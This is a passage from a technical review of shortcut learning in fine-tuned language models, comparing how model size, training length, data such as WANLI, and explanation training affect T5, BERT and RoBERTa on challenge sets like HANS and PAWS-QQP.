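| | RoBERTa | 1 | 89.7 (54.6%) | 18.4 (90.6%) |
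| | RoBERTa | 6 | 21.2 (87.4%) | 4.2 (96.0%) |
| PAWS-QQP | RoBERTa | 1 | 84.4 (51.5%) | 76.0 (57.0%) |
| | RoBERTa | 6 | 68.2 (56.0%) | 70.9 (59.4%) |
| | ELECTRA | 1 | 71.8 (53.4%) | 74.5 (61.2%) |
| | ELECTRA | 6 | 54.4 (62.3%) | 51.7 (67.9%) |
| ALSQA | ELECTRA | 1 | 37.1 (72.3%) | 18.1 (80.5%) |
| | ELECTRA | 6 | 35.9 (72.6%) | 18.8 (81.7%) |

The most striking result is for RoBERTa on HANS after one epoch. The base model got 9.7% of the conflicting examples right and the large model 81.4%, and the gap fell from 89.7 points to 18.4. On MNLI's development set, the large model was only 1.9 points better (87.8% against 85.9%). After six epochs, RoBERTa-large had nearly solved this part of HANS. (The published gap of 4.2 points doesn't match the accuracies beside it, which differ by 7.2, perhaps because each figure is a separate median.)

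Training for longer had about as large an effect as using a larger model. Five more epochs raised RoBERTa-base from 9.7% to 76.8% on the conflicting examples, while its development accuracy rose by 1.2 points. The gap between the two accuracies was then 21.2 points, close to RoBERTa-large's 18.4 after a single epoch. The minority-example explanation predicts this, since a smaller model that needs more exposure to the exceptions can get it by seeing them again. A comparison of model sizes therefore depends on when training stops. The two RoBERTa models were 71 points apart on the conflicting examples after one epoch and 17 points apart after six.

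Longer training did not narrow the gap on every task. On ALSQA, the gaps hardly changed between the first epoch and the sixth. When the models had to mark the answer in the passage instead of saying whether there was one, RoBERTa's gap grew slightly at both sizes. Bandel and colleagues suggest that some models drop the heuristic before the first epoch ends. They point out that ELECTRA-large's gap on ALSQA was 3.7 points wider halfway through the first epoch than at the end of training.

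### Where size did not help

In two of the four comparisons on PAWS-QQP, a paraphrase dataset, the larger model has the bigger gap, although Bandel and colleagues write that larger models do consistently better across tasks and models. After six epochs, RoBERTa's gap is 68.2 points at the base size and 70.9 at the large size. The large model gains 4.7 points on the aligned examples but only 2.0 on the conflicting ones, and it still gets three quarters of the conflicting ones wrong. ELECTRA-large does best of all the models, but it gets only 42.0% of the conflicting examples right. QQP's few exceptions to the shortcut do not seem to be enough to stop a model of this size from relying on it.

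After six epochs, BERT-base had a small gap on HANS, but its accuracy was close to chance. The smaller BERT models had similar results. BERT-mini (11 million parameters) had a gap of 28.4 points and a mean accuracy of 49.5%, and BERT-medium (about 42 million) had a gap of 37.1 points and a mean accuracy of 52.3%. BERT-large, at 75.3%, was the only BERT model that did clearly better than chance.

*Generalization in NLI* (Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers, 2021) reports a similar jump. It compares six sizes of BERT with RoBERTa and ALBERT, an encoder-only model that uses the same weights in every layer. The researchers fine-tuned each model on MNLI with two training programs, a widely used one and their own, and averaged at least three runs. The figures below are for all three parts of HANS.

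| Model | Parameters | HANS, standard program | HANS, own program |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 4.4 million | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| BERT-mini | 11.3 million | 51.0% | 52.3% |
| BERT-small | 29.1 million | 50.4% | 51.1% |
| BERT-medium | 41.7 million | 51.0% | 52.0% |
| BERT-base | 110 million | 54.0% | 69.0% |
| BERT-large | 340 million | 72.0% | 77.8% |
| ALBERT-base | 11 million | 66.6% | 69.2% |
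| ALBERT-large | 17 million | 70.6% | 70.5% |
| RoBERTa-base | 125 million | 73.1% | 77.7% |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 million | 80.0% | 82.1% |

From BERT-tiny to BERT-medium, the parameter count grows more than ninefold and MNLI accuracy rises by about 15 points with the standard training program, but HANS accuracy stays at chance. HANS accuracy improves only above a certain model size, which depends on the training program. BERT-base is still close to chance with the standard program but reaches 69% with the one written by Bhargava and colleagues. They attribute none of this 15-point difference between programs to the model's architecture, which was the same in both, and found that the better results required longer fine-tuning.

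### Size or pretraining?

Parameter count can't be the whole explanation, because ALBERT-base scores at least 15 points higher on HANS than BERT-mini, which has about the same number of parameters. RoBERTa-base matches BERT-large with just over a third as many parameters. Like larger models, ALBERT-base and RoBERTa-base may have a better grasp of language after pretraining, which can come from more text or a more efficient design as well as from size.

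Experiments on models without pretraining support this view. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, grouped test examples by their label and by whether a cue was present, then measured accuracy on the group where each model did worst. Larger BERT models did better on that group when they were pretrained and then fine-tuned on MNLI, but not when they were trained from scratch. All the models were trained to nearly 100% accuracy on the training data, so even those without pretraining had fitted nearly all the minority examples, but this was evidently not enough for them to learn the rule behind those examples.

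Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, varied the amount of pretraining text instead. They pretrained RoBERTa models on between 1 million and 1 billion words and compared them with the public RoBERTa-base, which was trained on about 30 billion. The fine-tuning task could be solved with either a grammatical rule or a shortcut, for example by checking whether the main verb ends in "-ing" or whether the sentence contains "the". They then replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the fine-tuning data with examples on which only the grammatical rule gave the right answer.

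Models with more pretraining generally needed fewer of these examples, and RoBERTa-base needed few or none. Models with little pretraining could recognise the grammatical features when nothing else predicted the label, but they still preferred the surface cue. Models needed much less text to learn to represent a feature than to learn to prefer it. The models pretrained on less text were also often smaller, so the experiment does not fully separate the effect of pretraining from that of model size.

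Bandel and colleagues tested whether larger models already have their advantage before any fine-tuning. They took 3,000 sentences from Wikipedia articles newer than the models and ranked them by probability using three sizes of GPT-2, a decoder-only model. They then compared perplexity on the most and least probable fifths. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts the words better, and a perplexity of 10 corresponds to choosing among ten equally likely words.

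| Model | Probable sentences, base → large | Improbable sentences, base → large |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 2.5 → 2.4 (4% lower) | 11.2 → 9.5 (15% lower) |
| RoBERTa | 2.4 → 2.2 (8% lower) | 14.1 → 9.4 (33% lower) |

The larger models do better mostly on improbable sentences. Bandel and colleagues speculate that the ability to handle such sentences later helps a model learn from minority examples, possibly because larger models can memorise more.

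This only weakly supports the explanation. A minority example can contain a probable sentence. "I don't care" is ordinary English, and only its combination with the hypothesis "I care" and the label is rare. The percentages also make the contrast look larger than it is, because perplexity can't go below 1, which leaves little room for improvement on the probable sentences. In log perplexity, which is closer to what training minimises, the improvements are roughly 4% and 7% for BERT and 10% and 15% for RoBERTa.

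Larger models don't always do better on minority examples, either. Pham and colleagues cite earlier work by Shiori Sagawa and others in which larger models did worse on rare groups when training gave those groups extra weight. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) also found cases where a larger model did worse on its weakest group. In that study, scaling generally helped when the researchers also used suitable pretraining and balanced the number of examples per label.

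### What must hold for T5

All the language models in the size experiments above are encoder-only, with at most 355 million parameters. The main studies date from 2020 to 2022, and Bandel and colleagues did most of their work two years before publishing it. These studies are now dated, but researchers still use the idea. For instance, Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, find minority examples by training a very small model and collecting the examples it gets wrong.

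The explanation applies to T5 only if the number of minority examples that a T5 model needs depends on what it learned in pretraining. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) tested this on T5, BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. The models had to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, for example by checking that the verb agreed with its subject. In the training data, a surface cue, such as a singular noun just before the verb, also went with the grammatical sentences. The researchers varied the share of training examples that contradicted the cue from 0% to 50%. They also measured how easily a classifier could extract the cue and the grammatical feature from each pretrained model.

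Models needed fewer minority examples when the grammatical feature was easier to extract relative to the cue. Across 20 combinations of feature and cue, the rank correlation between these two measures was −0.67 for T5 and −0.82 for BERT, so T5 seems to follow the same principle. T5 needed more minority examples than the other models, possibly because the researchers gave it a classification layer instead of letting it write its answer as text. They did not compare sizes of T5, so it has yet to be shown that larger T5 models make the right features easier to extract.

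In *How to Plant Trees in LMs*, Mueller and Linzen (2023) varied the size of T5-style models from 16 million to 220 million parameters and fine-tuned them on data with no minority examples. In one task, the models turned active sentences into passive ones. The object was always the second noun in training, so a model could learn to move either the object or the second noun. The test included sentences like "The salamander behind the ravens applauded the peacock", where the second noun is "ravens" but the object is "peacock".

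Many of the models moved the right noun, which a model that learns only from exceptions could not do. Tu and colleagues had concluded that pretrained models do not extrapolate to patterns missing from their training data. But for T5, at least, pretraining can sometimes create a preference for the right rule even without exceptions to learn from.

In Mueller and Linzen's experiments, depth mattered more than parameter count. With parameters and accuracy scaled to the same range, the slope of accuracy against parameters was 0.70 when the extra parameters came from more layers, 0.25 when they came from wider feed-forward networks, and 0.13 when they came from wider token representations. The original T5 family gets deeper only up to T5-Large, so if the same pattern holds at larger sizes, most of the benefit should come by that size. That would fit the results of Korakakis and colleagues, who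 report a gain of only about one point on HANS and PAWS from T5-Large to T5-3B. However, Mueller and Linzen tested models with at most 12 layers in each half, and T5-Large has 24 in each.

The training data must also give each size of T5 a similar chance to learn from the exceptions. T5 1.1 meets this condition, but the original T5 checkpoints don't. During pretraining, the original T5-Small was trained on the exceptions in MNLI and QQP more often than T5-11B was, which could hide an advantage of size.

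Finally, the explanation concerns what a model learns during training, so a prompted model can have learned only from exceptions to a shortcut that it saw during earlier training. For Flan-T5, those exceptions would mostly come from its instruction data.

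## Do larger T5 models rely less on shortcuts after fine-tuning?

After fine-tuning, larger T5 models do better on many challenge sets, but the improvement is uneven and seems to slow at around 3 billion parameters. Even the 11-billion-parameter model makes many errors on questions that use the same words but differ in meaning.

Most of the evidence comes from Gupta and colleagues, who fine-tuned all five T5 sizes and 14 other models. The others were encoder-only models (RoBERTa and DeBERTa-v3) and decoder-only models (GPT-2 and OPT), the largest with about 13 billion parameters. To choose their tests, they recorded the training and test datasets used in 177 papers on robustness from 2020 to 2022. They kept the 13 training datasets that appeared in at least four papers, which left 101 pairs of training and test sets. Some test sets are challenge sets, and others come from a different source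 than the training data.

They fine-tuned each model separately on each training dataset for three epochs. They averaged results over three random seeds, except for models too large to train on a single GPU. They report 51 runs per task, which fits 16 models with three runs each and three models with one. T5-11B is almost certainly one of those three, so its scores probably reflect a single run. When only the seed changed, BERT-base's accuracy on conflicting HANS examples had a standard deviation of 12 points.

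The T5 models were the original checkpoints, which Google had already trained on labelled tasks, including MNLI and QQP, so some of the tests from "different sources" were not new to them. For example, after fine-tuning on SNLI, T5-3B scored 88.9% on MNLI, only 3.3 points below its SNLI score. This is weak evidence of how well it handles unfamiliar data, because it had already trained on MNLI.

### Challenge-set scores

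For most tests, Gupta and colleagues give exact figures only for the model with the highest score or the smallest drop from its ordinary accuracy, and plot the others. This is enough to work out the ordinary SNLI accuracy of every T5 size, which rises from 88.4% for Small to 90.1% for Base, 91.2% for Large and 92.2% for 3B, and is 92.1% for 11B.

The table below shows the best challenge-set scores among models with at least 85% ordinary accuracy. All five T5 sizes reach that accuracy on SNLI, so none of them can have scored higher than these results after training on SNLI.

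| Test | Best score | Model | Heuristic gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS, lexical overlap | 98.9% | T5-11B | at most 2 points |
| HANS, subsequence | 70.3% | T5-3B | at most 59 points |
| HANS, constituent | 71.2% | DeBERTa-v3-Large | at most 58 points |
| PAWS-QQP | 50.9% | not named (T5-11B scored 50.8%) | at most 72 points for T5-11B |
| MNLI-hard | 88.4% | T5-11B | about 6 points |
| SNLI-hard | 85.5% | probably T5-11B | about 10 points |
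| ANLI, rounds 1, 2 and 3 | 66.0%, 53.5%, 49.6% | probably T5-11B | no known cue to measure |

T5-11B probably got the best scores on SNLI-hard and all three rounds of ANLI. Gupta and colleagues report each best score along with the drop from that model's ordinary accuracy. For each of these four test sets, the two numbers add up to 92.1%, which is T5-11B's accuracy on SNLI.

The gaps in the table are also calculations, since the study does not report aligned and conflicting examples separately. Each part of HANS has equal numbers of both, and neither accuracy can exceed 100%, so

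heuristic gap ≤ 2 × (100% − accuracy)

T5-11B scored 98.9% on the overlap part, so any gap must be very small. It must have got at least 97% of the conflicting examples right, compared with 16% for the BERT model in the original HANS study. But DeBERTa-v3-Base, which has 184 million parameters, scored 98.5% on the same part after fine-tuning on MNLI, so a model does not need 11 billion parameters to do this well.

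The other two parts of HANS are much harder for these models. T5-3B's 70.3% on the subsequence part could mean that it got all the aligned examples right and only about 41% of the conflicting ones. It had the best score on that part, ahead of T5-11B. A model that handles "The doctors visited the lawyer" correctly can evidently still conclude from "The senator near the lawyer danced" that the lawyer danced. (Gupta and colleagues also list a best score of 98.9% for HANS as a whole. That must be a mistake, because the best scores on its three equal parts average only 80.1%.)

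PAWS-QQP, the set of question pairs with shared words, remains difficult at every size. T5-11B scored 50.8%, above the 36% to 43% that Tu and colleagues got from pretrained BERT and RoBERTa models but below the 68.7% that always answering "not a paraphrase" would score. If T5-11B recognised 90% to 100% of the true paraphrases, as encoder-only models often do, it got only 28% to 33% of the conflicting pairs right, a gap of 57 to 72 points.

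MNLI-hard and SNLI-hard test another shortcut, guessing the label from the hypothesis alone. Suchin Gururangan and colleagues built them in 2018 from test items that a simple classifier got wrong when it saw only the hypothesis. That classifier was right on about 67% of SNLI and 53% of MNLI. Given those shares and T5-11B's overall accuracy, the model gets roughly 95% of the easy SNLI items and 94% of the easy MNLI items right, about 10 and 6 points more than on the hard items. Some of that difference may be because the hard items are harder for other reasons. T5-11B seems to depend much less on cues in the hypothesis than on shared words in PAWS-QQP.

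ANLI consists of NLI examples that people wrote, over three rounds, to fool the models of the time. The low scores show that these examples are hard, but they can't be attributed to any one shortcut because ANLI doesn't target a particular cue.

Part of the Stress Test, a 2018 NLI challenge set, targets a known shortcut by adding the phrase "and false is not true" to the text. The phrase doesn't change the right answer, but it contains "not", a word that often appears with the label "contradiction" in the training data. No accurate model scored above about 77% on these items, whereas the best scores on items with spelling errors were about 90%. Negation words therefore still mislead models of every size in the study, including T5-11B.

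The other test uses words like "no", which reverse the usual direction of an inference. "A dog barked" implies "An animal barked", but "No dog barked" does not imply "No animal barked". On the reversed cases, T5-11B had the smallest drop of all 19 models after fine-tuning on SNLI, yet it scored only 23.3%, below the 33% expected from guessing among three labels. The best score on cases with the usual direction was 79.4%. The models seem to apply the usual rule even where it gives the wrong answer. The sample is tiny, though, as 23.3% corresponds to 7 correct answers out of 30.

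### 53 simple tests of duplicate questions

Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues introduced CheckList in 2020 to test language models on basic skills, much as programmers test small pieces of software. Gupta and colleagues used 53 CheckList tests on models fine-tuned to recognise duplicate questions in QQP. Some tests use simple new questions. Others make a small change to an existing pair, such as adding a typo, and check that the model's answer stays the same. The rest make a change that should affect the answer, such as replacing the name in one of two duplicate questions.

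Ordinary accuracy on QQP was around 89% or higher for every model, but average CheckList accuracy was much lower, down to 51% for the smallest OPT model. T5-3B and T5-11B did better than the three smaller T5 models. The table shows how many of the 53 tests the best model of each type did very well or badly on. The last column gives the number of tests on which accuracy fell by at least 10 points from one size to another within the same family.

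| Best model of its type | At least 95% correct | Under 60% correct | Drops of 10 points or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large | 24 | 15 | 1 |
| DeBERTa-v3-Large | 24 | 12 | 1 |
| OPT-6.7B | 18 | 17 | 20 |
| GPT-2-XL | 14 | 19 | 10 |
| T5-11B | 24 | 8 | 12 |

T5-11B has the fewest very low scores, but it has no more near-perfect scores than RoBERTa-Large, despite having about 30 times as many parameters. On 14 of the 24 tests where T5-11B scored near-perfectly, accuracy was about the same at every T5 size, so scaling was not the reason for those scores. Only eight of the 53 tests showed a gain of at least 10 points from the smallest T5 model to the largest without a noticeable drop in between.

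The 12 large drops show that a bigger T5 can lack a skill that a smaller one has. T5 had more opportunities for a drop than RoBERTa or DeBERTa, because the study includes five sizes of T5 and two of each of the others. Some of the drops may be due to chance, especially those involving T5-11B, which was run only once.

On seven tests, no model scored above 60%. In one, models must decide whether "Is Elizabeth beating Adam?" and "Is Adam beating Elizabeth?" are duplicates. Another compares "Are dwarves warmer than men?" with "Are men warmer than dwarves?", and a third compares a question about whether someone is an educator or an accountant with one about whether that person is both. The questions in each pair share nearly all their words but mean different things, which makes them conflicting examples for the lexical-overlap heuristic. They are also far simpler than most sentences in PAWS,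 so T5-11B's failure on them makes it less likely that complicated grammar alone explains its low PAWS-QQP score.

T5-11B scored below 60% on eight tests, nearly all of which are among these seven, so its remaining weaknesses are mostly shared by every model in the study. Gupta and colleagues also fine-tuned two newer decoder-only models from 2023, LLaMA-2-13B and TüLU-2-13B, on QQP and found no improvement over T5-11B.

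### Changes of domain

Several other studies fine-tune more than one size of T5, but they mostly test whether a model can handle text from a new source. *GLUE-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) fine-tuned the Small, Base and Large versions of the original T5 on eight GLUE tasks and tested them on 15 datasets from other sources. For example, a model trained on film reviews had to classify product reviews.

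The table shows scores on the ordinary test followed by the average on the new datasets.

| Training data → new test data | Small | Base | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI → SNLI, SICK and another part of MNLI | 82.8 → 70.7 | 86.6 → 73.8 | 88.8 → 76.4 |
| RTE → SciTail and HANS | 70.4 → 64.0 | 83.4 → 73.9 | 89.9 → 81.5 |
| MRPC → QQP and Twitter | 89.1 → 71.6 | 91.2 → 70.9 | 92.0 → 72.7 |
| QQP → MRPC and Twitter | 89.1 → 67.2 | 90.1 → 73.2 | 90.6 → 72.3 |
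| Average over all eight tasks | 80.4 → 65.4 | 85.9 → 70.1 | 87.7 → 72.8 |

Larger T5 models score higher on the new datasets, mainly because they score higher in general. Average scores drop by 14.9 points for Small, 15.9 for Base and 14.9 for Large. As a share of ordinary performance, the measure Yang and colleagues use, the drops are 18.6%, 18.5% and 17.0%. By that measure, T5-Small loses about as much as RoBERTa-Large (18.5%), although it has about a sixth as many parameters. Yang and colleagues conclude that the type of model may matter more than its size.

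T5's early training complicates this conclusion. On the test that trains on MRPC, a small paraphrase dataset, T5-Small beats every model outside the T5 family, including ELECTRA-Large, which had the best average in the study. But T5 had already trained on QQP, one of the two new datasets in that test, so its advantage may come from task exposure instead of its architecture.

HANS is the only established challenge set for shortcuts in GLUE-X, which averages its scores with those for SciTail, a set of science questions turned into NLI examples. The combined score rises by 17.6 points from Small to Large, but this isn't strong evidence that size reduces reliance on shortcuts, because accuracy on RTE, the small NLI dataset used for training, rises by 19.5 points. The drop from RTE to the combined score is slightly larger for Large (8.4 points) than for Small (6.4). If the average gives both datasets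 equal weight, T5-Large must have scored at least 63% on HANS, but the averages don't show how HANS accuracy changes with size.

BOSS, a benchmark that Lifan Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2023, covers five tasks and 20 datasets. According to *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), each task has one large training dataset and three test datasets, which the designers chose because they came from different sources and caused a clear drop in accuracy. A few of the tests are adversarial, such as one that *Improving Black-box Robustness with In-Context Rewriting* (2024) describes as made from altered versions of toxic comments. But choosing datasets for the drop in accuracy does not identify its cause. *SAFT* (2024) fine-tuned T5-Large and T5-3B on BOSS to compare training methods for handling new domains, and found that its own method beat ordinary fine-tuning on the new datasets.

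Translation offers a cleaner example of a change of domain. *Who Needs Decoders?* (2023) fine-tuned T5 Small, Base and Large on translated talks and tested them on other kinds of text using BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a human one. The scores for Small, Base and Large were 37.3, 38.9 and 38.9 on news articles, and 27.1, 29.2 and 29.4 on medical texts. Most of the improvement came between Small and Base, but a low score doesn't necessarily mean that a translation model used a shortcut.

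A third kind of test is the adversarial attack, in which a program makes small edits to a text until a model changes its answer. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) attacked all five sizes of T5 and got inconsistent results. On one dataset, accuracy under attack rose steadily from 36% for Small to 73% for 3B. On another, it fell from 24% for Small to 5% for Large, then rose to 22% for 11B.

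These results are hard to interpret because an edit can change the meaning of the text. Gupta and colleagues used GPT-4 to check edited MNLI examples and found that three of the five attack programs they tried had changed the correct label about 40% of the time. A model that changes its answer on such an example may well be right. Gupta and colleagues also trained a simple detector that recognised many of the edited texts. After they discounted changed labels and detected attacks, the success rate of one attack on GPT-2-XL fell from 94.9% to 6%.

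### Does the benefit level off?

The main evidence that size helps is the gap between the two largest T5 models and the three smaller ones. T5-3B and T5-11B did better on CheckList and often had the smallest drops in accuracy on new tests. Across 68 classification tests, T5-11B had the smallest drop of all 19 models 14 times and T5-3B 12 times, compared with four times for the three smaller T5 models combined. The two largest models were also among the most accurate, so their small drops can't be explained by having little accuracy to lose, as a weak model's can.

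There is much less evidence of a benefit beyond 3 billion parameters. T5-11B is four times as large as T5-3B but no more accurate on SNLI, and it does worse on the subsequence part of HANS. Gupta and colleagues say the CheckList improvements level off within each family of models, and they see little sign that making the models larger would help. Korakakis and colleagues put the slowdown even earlier, with a gain of only about one point on HANS and PAWS from T5-Large to T5-3B.

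Such a small gain is hard to reconcile with the claim that T5-3B relies much less on shortcuts than T5-Large. The CheckList tests cover many skills, from recognising synonyms to tracking the order of events, so the higher average may not come from the tests with misleading word overlap. The results are consistent with a larger model having better general language skills but still treating shared words as evidence of a paraphrase when they predict paraphrases in its training data.

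The slowdown could also reflect how researchers have trained these models. For encoder-only models, longer fine-tuning can matter as much as size. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) fine-tuned BERT-base for three epochs, the same number Gupta and colleagues used, and notes that training for more than ten significantly improves HANS scores. In Bhargava and colleagues' experiments, BERT-large scored 77.8% on HANS overall. No accurate model in Gupta and colleagues' study could have scored above 80.1%, though some were more than 30 times as large as BERT-large. Longer training might therefore also raise the scores of the largest T5 models.

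Labelled data made up a smaller share of the larger models' pretraining, which could also hide some of the benefit of size. If early exposure to MNLI and QQP strengthens the shortcut, the smaller share could instead make the benefit look larger than it is.

An 11-billion-parameter model can learn to do better on parts of HANS where scores were low. When Gupta and colleagues trained T5-11B on WANLI, an NLI dataset designed to be higher quality, it did far better on the subsequence examples than any accurate model they had trained on SNLI or MNLI.

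## Do training data and method matter more than size?

On the subsequence part of HANS, where the hypothesis repeats consecutive words from the premise, the best of the accurate models trained on SNLI or MNLI scored 70.3%. T5-11B scored 97.8% after Gupta and colleagues trained it on WANLI, an NLI dataset about a quarter the size of MNLI. Training T5 to explain its answers has not brought a similar improvement. Experiments on RoBERTa suggest that a little ordinary fine-tuning can make a model rely more on word overlap.

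### Better data

In *WANLI* (short for "Worker-and-AI NLI"), Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) first looked for the most useful examples in MNLI. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on MNLI and recorded its confidence in the right answer after each epoch. They called an example ambiguous if this confidence varied a lot between epochs. Exceptions to a shortcut are often ambiguous because models take longer to learn them. The researchers then built the new dataset in four steps.

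1. They took the most ambiguous quarter of MNLI and grouped each example with four others that had the same label and that RoBERTa-large represented similarly. The examples in a group often called for the same kind of reasoning.
2. They showed each group to GPT-3, which wrote five new pairs on the same pattern.
3. They kept the half of the new pairs on which RoBERTa-large's confidence varied most.
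4. Two crowd workers labelled each pair and could also revise or discard it.

One group of examples used percentages that add up to 100. GPT-3 used an MNLI pair about defective parts to write the premise "1 percent of the seats were vacant" and the hypothesis "99 percent of the seats were occupied". The finished dataset has 107,885 examples.

WANLI still contains some spurious correlations. When the three labels are equally common, guessing would get 33% right, but a simple classifier that sees only the hypothesis gets 41.6% on WANLI and 49.6% on an MNLI sample of the same size. Some words, such as "second" and "was", also correlate with labels for no obvious reason. Liu and colleagues suspect that GPT-3 introduced these patterns.

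The table compares T5-11B's score after training on WANLI with the best score any accurate model in Gupta and colleagues' study got after training on older data.

| Test | Best model, older data | T5-11B, WANLI |
|---|---|---|
| HANS, lexical overlap | 98.9% | 99.0% |
| HANS, subsequence | 70.3% | 97.8% |
| HANS, constituent | 71.2% | 79.1% |
| ANLI, rounds 1, 2 and 3 | 66.0%, 53.5%, 49.6% | 70.1%, 58.9%, 52.7% |
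| SNLI CAD (SNLI items that people edited to change the label) | 82.9% | 76.2% |
| SNLI-hard | 85.5% | 74.1% |
| MNLI-hard | 88.4% | 79.3% |
| Breaking NLI (simple word knowledge) | 97.9% | 78.3% |

T5-11B scored 78.3% on WANLI's own test set. Gupta and colleagues call it more robust than earlier models because its accuracy was no lower on any part of HANS and only slightly lower on SNLI CAD and SNLI-hard. But a small drop from a low starting point is weaker evidence of robustness than high accuracy. On SNLI-hard, this model's accuracy dropped less than that of the best model trained on older data (4.2 points versus 6.6), but it got more items wrong (25.9% versus 14.5%).

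T5-11B's starting score of 78.3% is low partly because many WANLI labels are debatable. When two workers chose different labels, Liu and colleagues picked one of the two at random. Two of the researchers labelled 80 of these disputed examples and agreed only 49% of the time. No model can predict a random choice, so the score probably understates T5-11B's ability and makes its drops on cleaner tests look smaller. HANS also has only two labels, so 79.1% on its constituent part is less impressive than 78.3% on WANLI, which has three.

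The subsequence result is strong evidence even without a comparison to the starting point, because a score of 97.8% means the heuristic gap is at most 4.4 points. The previous best score allowed a gap of up to 59 points. On the constituent part, the gap could still be up to 42 points. This is a little surprising, because WANLI's crowd workers were told that "if X, then Y" implies neither X nor Y, and HANS uses sentences of this kind to test the constituent heuristic.

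Liu and colleagues also compared training datasets on T5-Base.

| Training data for T5-Base | Examples | HANS | ANLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 393,000 | 76.4% | 30.6% |
| MNLI plus altered SNLI pairs with high word overlap | 485,000 | 74.3% | 31.1% |
| MNLI with some examples replaced by ANLI's | 393,000 | 73.6% | 49.9% |
| WANLI | 103,000 | 86.3% | 38.2% |

Training on WANLI instead of MNLI raised the HANS score by 9.9 points. Adding pairs with high word overlap or examples that people had written to fool models did not raise it. The losses of two to three points may be chance, because *WANLI* reports one score per setting, with no spread across random seeds. The gain from WANLI is unlikely to be chance, because RoBERTa-large gained about as much (from 78.1% to 89.3%). RoBERTa-large had no labelled NLI data in its pretraining, so the gain doesn't depend on T5's early exposure to MNLI.

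*Mind the instructions* (2023) describes counterexamples to spurious correlations as an effective remedy, and WANLI may work partly by providing them. But choosing the right examples from MNLI isn't enough, as RoBERTa-large scored only 74.9% on HANS after training on 103,000 of MNLI's most ambiguous examples. Training on WANLI also lowered RoBERTa-large's accuracy on MNLI from 90.3% to 80.2%. Training on both datasets together kept MNLI accuracy at 89.9%, but most of WANLI's gain on HANS was lost, with the score falling to 82.0%.

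### Training on explanations

A model that learns why an answer is right might rely less on shortcuts. Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022) tested this idea in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, using the base and large sizes of T5 and BART (another encoder-decoder model) and the medium and large sizes of GPT-2. For T5, they used the LM-adapted checkpoints from which Flan-T5 starts, because the original T5 had already been trained on labelled NLI data.

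One version of each model was trained to write only the label, and another to write the label followed by a human-written explanation. In one example, the premise is about a couple playing in the tide with their son, and the hypothesis is that the family is sitting down for dinner. The second version learns to write "contradiction" and then explain that the family can't do both at once. Because the label comes first, the explanation can't influence it when the model answers a new question, so any benefit has to come from what the model learns in training.

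The researchers used between 1,000 and 100,000 SNLI examples and averaged the results over five random seeds. Besides HANS and SNLI-hard, they used a test that covers many cues at once. To build it, they found 3,496 cues that correlated with a label in SNLI's training data, nearly all of them single words. From the SNLI test set, they took 76 aligned examples, whose cues all pointed to the right label, and 333 conflicting examples, whose cues all pointed to a wrong label. The heuristic gap, which is the difference in performance between the two sets, is a noisy measure because there are only 76 aligned examples.

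Explanations lowered the HANS scores of both T5-Base and T5-Large at every amount of training data. With larger amounts, they also tended to lower accuracy on SNLI-hard and on the conflicting SNLI examples for every model except BART-large. Explanations narrowed T5-Large's heuristic gap when it had at least 5,000 training examples, but if they also lowered its accuracy on conflicting examples, they must have lowered its accuracy on aligned examples even more.

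Most of the effects were small for T5-Large with 1,000 training examples, as the exact results show. The last column gives results for a control in which the researchers shuffled the explanations so that each was paired with the wrong example.

| Test | No explanations | Change with explanations | Change with shuffled explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 84.0% | +0.3 | −0.7 |
| HANS | 51.5% | −1.1 | +3.0 |
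| SNLI-hard | 74.3% | −0.1 | −0.8 |
| Conflicting SNLI examples | 75.5% | −0.4 | −2.6 |
| Heuristic gap | 10.5 points | +2.1 | +3.3 |

With real explanations, only the change on HANS is much larger than its standard error (0.17 points). Even that change is weak evidence about shortcuts, because T5-Large started barely above chance on HANS. Shuffled explanations raised the HANS score, so the reasoning in the explanations probably did not cause the change.

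With little training data, explanations helped BART and GPT-2 slightly. For example, accuracy on the conflicting SNLI examples rose by 2.0 points for BART-large and 3.6 for GPT-2-medium. With more data, explanations made the smaller BART model and both GPT-2 models rely more on spurious correlations by some measures. Ross and colleagues speculate that T5 may have responded differently because of its pretraining, though they don't know why this would matter. LM-adapted T5 learned first to fill gaps in text and then to continue it, whereas BART learned only to fill gaps and GPT-2 only to continue text.

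The researchers repeated the experiment with commonsense questions, using up to 7,598 training examples. With the full training set, explanations tended to hurt both T5 models. With 1,000 examples, explanations improved T5-Base on questions with misleading cues, the only such gain in the study clearly larger than its standard error. On both tasks, larger models usually gained more, or lost less, from explanations than smaller models of the same family.

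### Fine-tuning less

A model might also learn a shortcut during fine-tuning that it would not otherwise use. Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021), in *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning*, tested this on RoBERTa-large, an encoder-only model. RoBERTa learns to fill in blanks during pretraining, so they wrote each NLI pair as the premise followed by a question mark, a blank and the hypothesis. They counted "yes" in the blank as entailment, "maybe" as neutral and "no" as contradiction. This let them score the model zero-shot, meaning without any training on the task. They then fine-tuned it on 16 to 512 examples per label.

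The table shows the results with 512 examples per label. The Scramble Test is a challenge set of sentence pairs such as "The woman is more cheerful than the man" and "The man is more cheerful than the woman". Scores for QQP and PAWS are F1, which combines precision and recall, and the others are accuracy.

| Test | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 51.1 | 84.3 | 82.7 |
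| HANS | 62.6 | 54.8 | 60.2 |
| QQP | 35.4 | 82.1 | 81.5 |
| PAWS | 51.8 | 29.6 | 37.1 |
| SNLI | 49.7 | 88.1 | 87.6 |
| Scramble Test | 64.7 | 50.1 | 55.4 |

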